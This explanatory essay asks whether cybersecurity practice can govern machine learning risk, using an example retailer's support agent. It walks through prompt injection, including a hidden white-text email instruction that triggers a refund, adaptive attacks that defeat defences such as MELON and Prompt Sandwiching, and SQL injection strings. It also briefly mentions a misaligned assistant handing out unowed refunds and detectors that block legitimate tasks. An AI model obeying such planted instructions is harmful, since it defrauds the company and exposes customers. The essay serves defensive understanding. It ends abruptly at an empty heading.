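# Whether cybersecurity skills and threat models are enough to govern machine learning risk

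## The question and the terms it needs

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computers, networks and data from people who would steal, alter or disable them. Machine learning is a way of making software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Companies use it to forecast demand, price insurance and answer customers. Machine learning risk is the chance that such software harms the company or anyone its outputs affect, through an attack, a mistake or a bad use. Governing that risk means deciding which uses are acceptable, who is responsible for them and how to detect failures.

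In many companies, much of this work has gone to the security team. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), which summarises a survey of 300 IT and security professionals, security teams lead the protection of AI in 53% of organisations. Google paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), a poll of more than 3,400 people in audit, security, privacy and related jobs, 28% placed ultimate responsibility with the board or executives, 18% with the chief information or technology officer, and only 13% with the chief information security officer (CISO), who runs the security team. Another 20% did not know. The two results are compatible, since a security team can do the daily work while the board is ultimately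 responsible.

The question is whether a cybersecurity team's concepts, threat models and skills are enough to govern machine learning risk. People who argue about this tend to make three claims together: that the work needs security skills, that it needs nothing else, and that it needs a new vocabulary. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others.

The claim that cybersecurity skills and threat models are necessary is the easiest to defend. Someone can steal the password to a company's AI service, or prevent that theft, without knowing anything about machine learning. For *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems*, Shukla, Parada and Pearlson (2021) reviewed earlier work and then interviewed managers, developers and security specialists at 15 organisations. They concluded that machine learning brings its own security problems, but that AI systems still face many of the same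 threats as other systems and need many of the same protections.

The claim that cybersecurity skills and threat models are enough to govern machine learning risk is much stronger than the claim that they help. It is false if a competent security team would miss even one kind of serious harm, so evidence that security skills help cannot establish it, however plentiful that evidence is.

Vocabulary is separate from skill. A team may have the right skills and still give a problem a misleading name, or learn all the new names and be no better at fixing problems. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out to standardise terms because security and machine learning specialists use different ones. For example, researchers who study attacks on models tend to say "privacy"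 where security specialists say "confidentiality", and they include theft of the model under "privacy". Official terms also change while the subject stays the same. Hamin (2026), in the draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, uses "SI systems", short for Super Intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI systems".

### What a security team does

An online retailer might run a support assistant, which is software built on a language model that reads customer emails, looks up orders and can issue refunds. A security team responsible for the assistant would want to identify the assets at risk. An asset is anything whose loss, theft or corruption would matter. Here, the assets include customers' addresses and order histories, the money that pays for refunds, and the credentials (passwords and digital keys) the assistant uses to log in to other systems.

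The team then builds a threat model, a structured account of what it is protecting, what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and what the team does about it. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter on AI security from No Starch Press, describes the usual procedure. The team draws the system's boundaries, lists the assets, maps how data moves between the parts, and then lists threats and ranks them by severity and likelihood. On the diagram, the team marks zones of trust. A customer's browser counts as low trust, because anyone may be using it, and the company's own database counts as high trust. The attack surface is all the routes by which an attacker could get in. One line in the support assistant's threat model might describe a stranger who writes in from a new email account, poses as a customer, and receives that customer's home address in reply.

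That requires a vulnerability, a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. The policy here is that customers see only their own orders. The vulnerability might be that the assistant looks up any order number in an email without checking who sent it. In ordinary software a programmer can usually find the faulty line and correct it, but this is often impossible in a trained model.

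Controls are technical or organisational measures that lower a risk. Some prevent an incident, and others detect one or help the company respond. The company could compare the sender's address with the address on the order, log every refund, and hold any refund above $50 until an employee approves it. It should also apply least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions required for its task. The assistant has to read orders but never has to delete them, so its account should not have permission to delete them.

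No set of controls brings the risk to zero. Suppose that, besides the $50 threshold, the company limits the assistant to 40 automatic refunds a day. A fraudster who gets past everything else can still take 40 × $50 = $2,000 a day. That exposure is part of the residual risk, which remains after controls are in place and which someone must accept. Deciding how much to accept is as much a commercial decision as a technical one, because a lower limit would also slow refunds to honest customers.

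Security teams commonly sort what they protect under three properties, known from their initials as the CIA triad:

- Confidentiality: only authorised people can see the information. The assistant breaches it by sending one customer's address to another.
- Integrity: nobody alters or deletes information without authority. A forged refund record is a breach.
- Availability: systems and data work when people need them. A flood of junk emails that stops the assistant from answering is a breach.

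Businesses weigh confidentiality, integrity and availability differently. No Starch Press notes that banks tend to put confidentiality and integrity first. Hospitals often put availability first. Vassilev and colleagues group attacks on machine learning into nearly the same three categories, but for models that generate text or images they had to add a fourth, misuse, for attacks that get around a developer's restrictions on a model's output. A user who gets a chatbot to produce dangerous instructions may not have stolen, altered or disabled anything.

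Much of the work is more routine than this analysis suggests. *Information Security Handbook* (Marron, 2026), a draft NIST guide for executives, covers governance, risk management, staff training, system configuration management, planning for disruptions, and incident response.

### Models, systems and agents

An AI model consists of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm scores the model's errors on a set of examples and adjusts the parameters to lower this score, called the loss. To train a fraud detector, a developer might supply past orders, each labeled "fraud" or "honest". A language model is trained on unlabeled text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token,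 so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a typical training sequence for a language model. Pre-training on vast amounts of internet text gives the model general abilities, including some that its developer does not want. Fine-tuning on a smaller set of ideal answers makes it behave like an assistant. People then compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training rewards the language model for answers that the second model rates highly. Different organisations often handle different stages, and a company that rents a model may have had no part in any of them.

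Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed until a developer trains the model again. Shukla and colleagues studied exceptions, systems that keep learning from incoming data, and counted such feedback loops among the features that create distinct security concerns. The company that runs the support assistant steers its model mainly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language that the software places before each customer's email. The software can also fetch relevant documents, such as the refund policy, and add them to the input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The instructions make some outputs more likely than others, but they don't determine the output for any given email the way a line of conventional code would.

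An AI system is a model together with the software, data, tools and people around it. The distinction matters for risk because a model by itself only produces output, and the rest of the system determines whether a bad output just appears as an odd sentence on a screen or causes money to leave an account.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. It works in a loop in which the model outputs a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step. Official attention now centres on agents. NIST (2026) announced the new draft taxonomy as concentrating on attacks on agentic systems.

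### How the support assistant works

The support assistant is an agent. Suppose the company rents its model from an outside provider, and a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The message then takes this path.

| Data flow | Who controls the content | Permission the assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the support mailbox | Anyone with an email account | Read the mailbox |
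| Software joins the system prompt, the refund policy and the email into one text and sends it to the model | The company for the prompt and policy, the sender for the email | Use the provider's model |
| The model requests an order; the software fetches it and adds it to the text | Mostly the company, though customers type parts of the record, such as delivery notes | Read orders |
| The model requests a refund; the software instructs the payment service | The model, through its output | Issue refunds |
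| The software sends the reply | The model, through its output | Send email in the company's name |

Vassilev and colleagues show the typical company deployment with the same parts: a model, software that coordinates it, outside data sources, and outside applications that the model can trigger.

The permission to read orders has to cover every customer, because the company cannot know who will write next, but each customer is entitled to see only their own orders. Something must therefore limit access in each conversation to the orders of the customer who wrote. If conventional code does this by fetching only a verified sender's orders, the security team can test it like any other code. If the company relies on a sentence in the system prompt instead, the protection of every customer's address depends on how the model responds to a particular email.

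### What people mean by "AI security"

The phrase has at least three meanings, and two people can agree that AI security is urgent while worrying about different things.

It often means protecting AI systems from attackers, who might steal a model, corrupt its training data, or send the support assistant an email with hidden instructions to refund an order that never existed. It can also mean using AI in attack or defence, as when criminals generate convincing fraudulent emails or a security team has a model sort through its alerts. People who work on AI safety frequently use it to mean protecting people from AI systems, including systems that nobody has attacked. Their concerns include misalignment, in which a model pursues ends or uses means that its developer or user did not intend. In a mild case, a support assistant rewarded during training for ending complaints quickly might hand out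 refunds that customers are not owed.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, divides the field into Secure, Defend and Thwart. Secure concerns protecting AI systems, and its examples include customer service, which is what the support assistant does. Defend concerns security teams' use of AI, and Thwart concerns attackers who use AI. Cuthill said in NIST's announcement that every organisation will eventually have to deal with all three. None of them covers protecting people from AI systems as such, and the draft explicitly excludes considerations beyond cybersecurity.

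The meanings of "safety" and "security" overlap. In *AI security*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues that many core problems in AI safety involve some form of security failure, and that the methods and mindset resemble those of other cybersecurity work. For example, a model that obtains credentials it should not have is a security problem, whatever led it to do so.

Governing machine learning risk means protecting AI systems from attackers and protecting people from AI systems. AI-assisted attack and defence are only marginally part of it. A tool that sorts security alerts is itself an AI system that needs governing, and criminals who use AI to write better fraudulent emails will send some of them to the support assistant. Security staff may not divide their attention this way. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 52% of respondents named data exposure as their top security concern,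 while 12% named damage to a model's integrity and 10% named the poisoning of its training data. The question asked only for a top concern, so the low figures do not mean that respondents ignored the other risks, but the most familiar risk seems to come first.

There are three broad positions on whether security is enough. The first, which No Starch Press describes as common, is that conventional security suffices because AI models run inside larger computer systems, whose existing defences should deal with most of the threats.

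Others think security is enough if it is extended to machine learning, much as security teams extended their practice to cloud computing. Megas and colleagues take a similar approach within cybersecurity. They assume an organisation already has a security programme and provide AI-specific considerations to add to it.

The remaining view is that security covers only part of the risk, however far anyone extends it. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026), an article from a firm that advises security executives, argues that the CISO should lead on AI because security leaders combine technical depth with experience of managing risk and working across departments. But it also places bias, regulation and transparency partly outside the traditional scope of cybersecurity. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, out of their taxonomy.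 The taxonomy therefore does not cover a support assistant that misreads the refund policy and turns away a customer with a valid claim.

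## What counts as a vulnerability in a trained model

Security teams have a routine for flaws in ordinary software. Someone finds the flaw, it gets an identifier in a public catalogue and a severity score, the supplier issues a patch, and someone tests that the patch works. Flaws in trained models fit this routine badly at most steps, so security teams have new things to learn. Security specialists have spent several years working out how much of the routine to keep.

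### The ordinary life of a software flaw

Suppose the retailer's website runs on version 2.2.31 of Apache, a common web server program. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses that version to show how mechanical handling a known software flaw can be. A scanner reads the version number, looks it up and reports that it has the flaw CVE-2017-9788. The security team installs a newer version, and nobody at the retailer needs to understand the flaw.

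Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international programme that catalogues publicly known flaws. Numbering authorities, many of them software suppliers, assign an identifier to each flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported a total of 48,171 CVEs for 2025 and one engineer's forecast of 70,135 for 2026.

The person who finds a flaw normally tells the supplier first and keeps it secret until a patch is ready, which is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. To rate the severity, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and a formula turns the answers into a score of up to 10. The supplier's programmers correct the code, repeat the attack and check that it fails. Conventional code usually does the same thing given the same input, so one failed attempt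 is fairly good evidence that the patch stops that attack.

Identifiers also determine which flaws get attention. Spring and colleagues, who worked at the CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability-handling group at Carnegie Mellon University, note that when US government rules refer to patching "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in NIST's National Vulnerability Database. That database accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier, so a flaw without one can be overlooked.

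### How flaws in models differ

In July 2022, research centres at Georgetown and Stanford universities brought together security specialists, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials to compare AI flaws with ordinary software flaws. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the results and describes four differences.

Flaws in a model come from the interaction of its training data with its training algorithm. Developers often can't predict them before training is complete, and they can't test every possible input afterwards. Researchers have found many such flaws by constructing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model err. In one case that Spring and colleagues discuss, a pattern printed on a T-shirt hid the wearer from two popular image models that detect people. By 2020, researchers had published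 more than 1,900 papers on attacks against models, but identifying what in a model causes such flaws is harder than finding them.

Patching a model may mean retraining it, which can be expensive or impossible and can make the model worse at handling legitimate inputs. Musser and colleagues add that it is hard even to define a patch for a model. Researchers have shown that a model can meet some formal definitions of being patched and still contain the flaw, and retraining may introduce new flaws. The retailer depends on its provider for any retraining, but it can change the software around the model, for example by filtering incoming emails or lowering the refund limit.

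Security specialists distinguish remediation, which removes a flaw or retires the system that contains it, from mitigation, which makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful. For the T-shirt, Spring and colleagues suggest two mitigations. A site could require everyone to wear a uniform and have people enforce the rule, or it could switch to infrared cameras with a model trained on infrared images, because a pattern of heat is harder to produce than a printed shirt. Neither measure would repair the original model. Musser and colleagues expect organisations to rely more on mitigation and to leave AI systems with known flaws online. System administrators already do this with conventional software when a patch is troublesome, so AI systems differ partly in degree.

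Model flaws can also vary with version and context. Some companies retrain their models continually on new data, and others adapt copies of one central model for many devices. An attack or mitigation that works on one copy may fail on the next. If the provider updates the support assistant's model, the retailer can no longer trust earlier test results. Scanning doesn't solve this, because the model inside a product is rarely identified. One of the image models that the T-shirt fooled had versions in several programming frameworks, and Spring and colleagues found no list of the products that used them.

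The remaining difference is that people often cannot agree on whether a model's behaviour is a flaw at all.

### Sunglasses and face recognition

Sunglasses make a person harder for a face recognition system to identify. Musser and colleagues use this example to show how hard it is to separate an attack from normal behaviour. The wearer might be hiding from the camera or might have just come in from the sun, and the image is the same in both cases.

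We can tell whether a model's error exposes a vulnerability only if someone has stated the security policy. Suppose a shop uses a camera to estimate how many customers come back. If the system misses a face, the estimate gets slightly worse, but this violates no security policy. Now suppose an office door should open only for employees, and the system decides who is one by recognising faces. If it fails to recognise an employee in sunglasses, the employee can't get in, but the policy has held. If patterned glasses make it mistake a stranger for an employee, the policy has failed and the system has a vulnerability, even if the stranger didn't mean to fool it.

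Models make errors without any attacker, so a policy of no errors would be useless. Spring and colleagues suggest that the policy could be an acceptable error rate, though they warn that security analysts may find such policies hard to reason about. A made-up example shows one difficulty. A stadium compares visitors' faces with photographs of people it has banned, and its policy is to miss no more than 5% of them. The system misses 2% of banned visitors with bare faces and 40% of those in sunglasses. If 5% of banned visitors wear sunglasses, the overall rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, which is within the policy. But any banned visitor who learns this can raise his chance of getting in from 2% to 40% by wearing sunglasses. If half of all banned visitors wear them, the overall rate is 21%.

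An average error rate describes how a model performs on the inputs people happen to supply, but a security policy also has to cover the inputs an adversary would choose. The stadium's managers must therefore decide what error rate they will tolerate when someone is trying to fool the model, and they can't settle that by measuring the model more carefully.

Musser and colleagues acknowledge that it can be unclear what counts as a flaw outside AI too, and that the CVE process generally lets a product's owner decide. With AI, the owner may be hard to identify. For the support assistant, one organisation may have built the model, another may have fine-tuned it, and the retailer wrote the system prompt.

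### The case for keeping the existing processes

Despite these differences, the workshop participants preferred to extend existing processes and did not recommend a separate system. Musser and colleagues report that standard risk management frameworks can be used to analyse AI flaws, and that participants thought CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure were probably broad enough for many of them. A company can list the support assistant's model as an asset, record a known flaw, choose a mitigation and have someone accept the residual risk without a patch.

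The same report cautions organisations against giving AI flaws to existing security teams without more training and resources, because those teams don't normally have the expertise to assess them. The workshop's conclusions suggest that security can be extended to machine learning but is not yet enough. These conclusions are expert judgements made before companies widely gave language models tools to act with, and they don't show how well the extended processes work.

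### Identifiers

When the workshop met, the CVE programme had little experience with models. By September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a flaw in a machine learning model, which let attackers copy an email spam filter and so get past it. Spring and colleagues had mentioned another candidate, a flaw in Face ID that Apple resolved by improving its models.

Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning routinely received CVE identifiers. Their main test case was a notice that the CERT Coordination Center had already published as VU#425163, which warned that attackers could cause arbitrary errors in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way to reduce a model's loss. They went through the CVE rules of the time clause by clause and concluded that the flaw qualified for an identifier. The paper didn't settle the matter, however,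 and several of them, along with other analysts at the centre, were still inclined to treat the flaw as a general category of weakness. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no supplier was responsible for a fix. Many models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also require staff to promptly fix every flaw with a CVE identifier, and nobody knew how to do that for this one.

The present rules can cover flaws in models. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, a numbering authority must not decide whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis that a product uses AI. The 2024 version already contained this provision. Numbering authorities should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and also when they can't reach a clear decision after reasonable effort. If there is no secure way to use an underlying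 specification, a single identifier covers it.

By contrast, under another rule, the ability to get past "inherently imperfect" detection does not normally count as a vulnerability. If the retailer buys a filter that flags suspicious emails, a fraudster who words an email to get past it has probably not revealed a vulnerability, unless the filter is fundamentally ineffective or its maker implemented it wrongly.

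The CVE Program has concentrated on the software around models. The January *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) report that its AI working group surveyed members on when to assign identifiers and got "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves.

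CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, for example, lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue by prompt injection. In prompt injection, a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. The identifier applies to numbered versions of GitLab, and the entry shows which later versions are unaffected. A customer's security team could handle this flaw the same way as the Apache one.

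NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this approach as a general principle. It argues that an identifier is useful when it helps people find and repair a particular weakness. All models are susceptible to adversarial examples, so on this view a separate entry for each model would add noise. NVIDIA makes one exception, for models whose training data someone has deliberately corrupted to plant a hidden behaviour, because users can identify and remove the specific model that was compromised.

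The practical part of this argument is persuasive, since a catalogue with an identical entry for every model would help nobody. The argument from definition is weaker. NVIDIA relies on the part of the CVE definition about harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, but the definition also includes behaviours that allow the violation of a security policy. A model that approves a false refund claim can fit that description even if it works as its developer trained it to.

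The retailer's more immediate problem is that a flaw in how its support assistant combines emails, instructions and tools may never get a CVE identifier. If the retailer built the assistant for its own use, nobody else has to act on the flaw, so there is little reason to publish an identifier. A scanner that searches for known CVEs could then find no problems with the assistant, even though anyone with an email account could exploit the flaw.

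### Severity scores

Spring and colleagues also tried to score the gradient descent flaw. CVSS asks for the reasonable worst case, and they answered as follows.

| CVSS question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on a network | Some systems accept input remotely |
| How complex is the attack? | Low | Attackers can automate it |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None | Some systems take input without a login |
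| Does a user have to do anything? | No | The model processes the input by itself |
| Can the harm spread beyond the flawed component? | Yes | A model may control a car or robot |
| Harm to confidentiality | None | They set it aside |
| Harm to integrity | High | The attacker controls the model's answer |
| Harm to availability | High | A misled car could crash |

The result is a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. Spring and colleagues doubted that this was reasonable and suspected that CVSS was at fault. A training method can end up in a car or in a program that sorts holiday photographs, so its worst case has almost no limit. They expected individual models to score above 9.0 for the same reason. If nearly every model flaw is rated critical, the scores cannot help a team decide what to fix first.

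The most developed attempt at a replacement is AIVSS, a scoring system for agents from OWASP, an organisation best known for its list of common security risks in web applications. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The system starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it with ten factors that can amplify the harm when an agent is involved. This suits the support assistant, where the same misreading of an email matters more if the model can issue refunds than if it can only draft replies. OWASP warns that the factor scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them, so a score of 8 need not represent twice the risk of a 4. The version number also suggests that the system is unfinished.

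Independent checks on ordinary severity scores have become less common. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that NIST no longer routinely publishes its own score for a flaw if the numbering authority has supplied one. Since many numbering authorities are suppliers, the only score for a flaw in an AI product may come from the company that sells it. At a forum hosted by the CVE Program in July, one speaker warned that reports written with AI can overstate severity, and that models do better when they answer the CVSS questions one by one than when they produce a score directly. Most of the discussion concerned the many flaws that AI tools now find in ordinary software, and flaws in models received far less attention (CVE Program, 2026).

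### Disclosure without a patch

Coordinated disclosure works because the secrecy ends when the patch is released. If nobody can patch a model flaw, the secrecy may never end. Musser and colleagues report that participants at the workshop disagreed about what to do in that case. One thought the lack of a patch made longer secrecy desirable, since publication would help attackers. Another thought it removed the main reason for secrecy, and that users should hear about the flaw quickly so they could apply mitigations. The participants did not reach a consensus.

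Which of them is right seems to depend on whether users can act on the information. The retailer could respond to a warning about its rented model by having an employee handle every refund for a week, but someone whose face is in a police database has no similar way to respond.

Researchers and security teams also disclose flaws differently. Spring and colleagues observed that academics who attack models tend to publish without warning anyone, partly because they face pressure to publish quickly and often have no obvious supplier to warn. Some companies have offered rewards for reports of flaws in their models, but Musser and colleagues found that these early schemes mostly dealt with bias and fairness.

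The CVE programme's 2026 rules require each numbering authority to publish guidance on how it assigns identifiers within the disclosure process. They don't impose a particular disclosure policy, so a finder's experience will depend on which company receives the report. According to Infosecurity Magazine, US officials want AI companies to take a larger part in the programme, and some may become numbering authorities. That would at least give finders a known place to send reports about those companies' products.

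### Flaws that succeed by chance

A language model's software usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same email can produce a harmless reply one time and an improper refund the next. This makes the last step of the routine, testing that the patch works, less reliable.

Suppose a fraudulent email obtains a refund 1% of the time. If the tries are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. After 300 tries, it is about 95%.

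If an email gets an assistant to issue a fraudulent refund 1% of the time, a tester who sends it once has a 99% chance of seeing it fail and marking the assistant as safe. Ten tries will miss the flaw about 90% of the time, and the tester needs 299 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. Even if 100 tries all fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, because an attack with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. A fraudster who sent 100 emails with a 3% success rate would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one refund.

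Patches become hard to verify for the same reason. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1%, a run of 100 tries would produce no successes 90% of the time, but it would also have produced none 37% of the time before the retraining. A fraudster can cancel this tenfold improvement by sending ten times as many emails. A useful test report would give the number of tries, the number of successes and the range of rates consistent with them, instead of a pass or a fail.

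CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. The closest of its eight base metrics is attack complexity, which can only be "low" or "high". For example, a flaw might expose highly confidential data to anyone on the internet, without a login or a user's help, and do no other harm. Its score under CVSS version 3.1 is 7.5 if the complexity is low and 5.9 if it is high. An attack that works half the time could get the same score as one that works once in 10,000 tries.

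For the retailer, money is a better measure. At a 1% success rate and $50 a refund, each fraudulent email is worth 50 cents on average, and a fraudster would need about 4,000 emails a day to reach the daily limit of $2,000. The severity of the flaw therefore depends heavily on how many emails the company accepts from one person. With a limit of five per sender, each account has only a 4.9% chance of getting a refund. But a fraudster with 100 accounts can send 500 emails, which raises the chance of at least one refund to 99%.

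These figures assume that the tries are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose that 2% of possible wordings work half the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is still 1%. But a fraudster who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 2% chance of success, because that wording probably never works. If he writes a new email each time, the chance returns to 63%. Likewise, a tester who repeats one email 100 times learns almost nothing about other wordings.

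Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, because someone who reads the assistant's replies can improve the next attempt. If the success rate starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after every failure, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 99.8%. Tests that send each email on a fixed list only once will tend to understate the risk from a fraudster who learns in this way.

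## Prompt injection compared with SQL injection

Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, an attack that security teams already know. SQL injection has affected websites for nearly 30 years, and there is a reliable defense against it. If the same defense worked for language models, a security team could use its existing skills to protect the support assistant.

### How SQL injection works and what cures it

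SQL is the language that most business software uses to query databases. Suppose the retailer's website has a box where customers type an order number, and badly written software pastes whatever they type into the middle of a query:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '1042'`

The quotation marks tell the database where the order number begins and ends. A fraudster can type a quotation mark of his own and follow it with more SQL, for example `1042' OR 'a'='a`. The query then becomes:

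`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '1042' OR 'a'='a'`

Since "a" always equals "a", every order meets the condition, and the database returns all of them. The cure is a parameterised query, which works like this:

1. The software sends the database a query with a placeholder, `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ?`.
2. The database parses the query and fixes its structure, which is a search of one table for one value.
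3. The software sends the customer's text separately.
4. The database uses that text only as a value. It looks for an order whose number is literally `1042' OR 'a'='a`, finds none and returns nothing.

Cleverer wording doesn't help the fraudster, because the database never parses his text as SQL. The security team can also read the website's code and confirm that every query is built this way. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a change in structure, rather than better recognition of malicious queries, solved SQL injection.

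### A hidden instruction in an email

Now suppose the fraudster emails the support assistant about a late parcel. He adds a passage below the complaint, in white letters on a white background, saying that a manager has approved a refund and the assistant should issue it. An employee who opened the email would see only the complaint. The assistant's software passes all the text, including the hidden passage, to the model, which may then request the refund.

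The closest equivalent to a placeholder would be a pair of labels around the email, with a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to ignore any instructions between them. This makes some attacks less likely to work, but nothing forces the model to obey. The labels, the system prompt and the email all reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and any of them can affect its output. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the difference to SQL's formal grammar, which lets a parser separate code from data and has no equivalent in natural language. They cite measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably got models to separate instructions from data.

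A website can treat an order number purely as data without losing any function, because the number never has to act as a command. But a customer service assistant exists to handle requests such as "please refund my parcel", so even a model that could perfectly distinguish instructions from data would still need some way to decide which of a stranger's requests to grant.

### The NCSC's argument

The best-known case against the SQL comparison is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. David C had noticed that many web security specialists assumed the two attacks were conceptually alike, and he considered this assumption dangerous.

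David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles instructions and data differently, and the queries enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so it has no inherent distinction to enforce. Developers try to add one by detecting attacks, training models to prioritise genuine instructions, or marking which text is data, but he argues that all of these lay the distinction over a technology that lacks it. He concludes that companies should reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

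The premises are correct, and they show that nobody can currently guarantee a model's resistance, but not how often attacks will succeed. Training could in principle make a model ignore planted instructions so reliably that few companies would worry, and David C accordingly claims only a "good chance" that the problem will persist. The argument also covers only what happens inside a prompt, so a company may still be able to enforce a boundary elsewhere in the system.

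### The inherently confusable deputy

David C suggests replacing the comparison with another old concept, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges for a person who lacks them. Suppose the retailer's invoice program can open every customer's invoice. A customer changes the invoice number in a web address, and the program fetches a stranger's invoice for him. A programmer can fix this by making the program check each time whether the customer may see that invoice.

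David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no fix like the one for SQL injection exists inside the model. Designers should therefore assume that the model will sometimes act for the wrong person. When a model can use tools, he says, the impact of prompt injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

If a stranger directly controlled the support assistant's refund tool, the existing limits would stop him from taking more than $2,000 a day. If he controlled the order lookup, and its account could read every order, he could collect every customer's home address. If he controlled outgoing email, he could write to people in the company's name. Only the refund tool has a cap, although it looks like the most dangerous of the three because it moves money.

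The post also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. An attacker will probably have to refine the attack, so a series of failed tool calls may expose it before it succeeds. David C advises companies to distrust any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

### Tests against attackers who adapt

Developers used to test most defences against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew the defence and adapted their attacks to beat it. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's restrictions.

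The automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed wordings, scored how well each one worked, and used the scores to produce better ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising attempts. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for success. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The main results for prompt injection were as follows.

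| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
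| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Some of these defences had looked excellent against fixed attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

An attacker can adapt to the way a particular defence works. MELON, for example, runs the model twice, once normally and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON treats the call as coming from an instruction in the material and raises an alarm. The automated attacker got around this by telling the model to ignore the planted instruction if it was only summarising. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, failed against an attack that presented the malicious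 action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, many tries and access to each detector's confidence score, so these percentages don't predict how many fraudulent emails would succeed. The tests also differed from one defence to the next, so the percentages don't rank the defences. They do show that a low score against a fixed list is weak evidence of how a defence would fare against a determined opponent. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

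Detectors can also keep an agent from completing legitimate tasks, which attack figures don't measure. PromptGuard discards any document it flags, along with whatever the agent needed from it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) reports research in which an agent behind PromptGuard finished only 16% of its users' tasks under one attack. For example, a support assistant that discards every suspicious complaint is safe from prompt injection but ignores some customers who are owed money.

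### Models released in 2026

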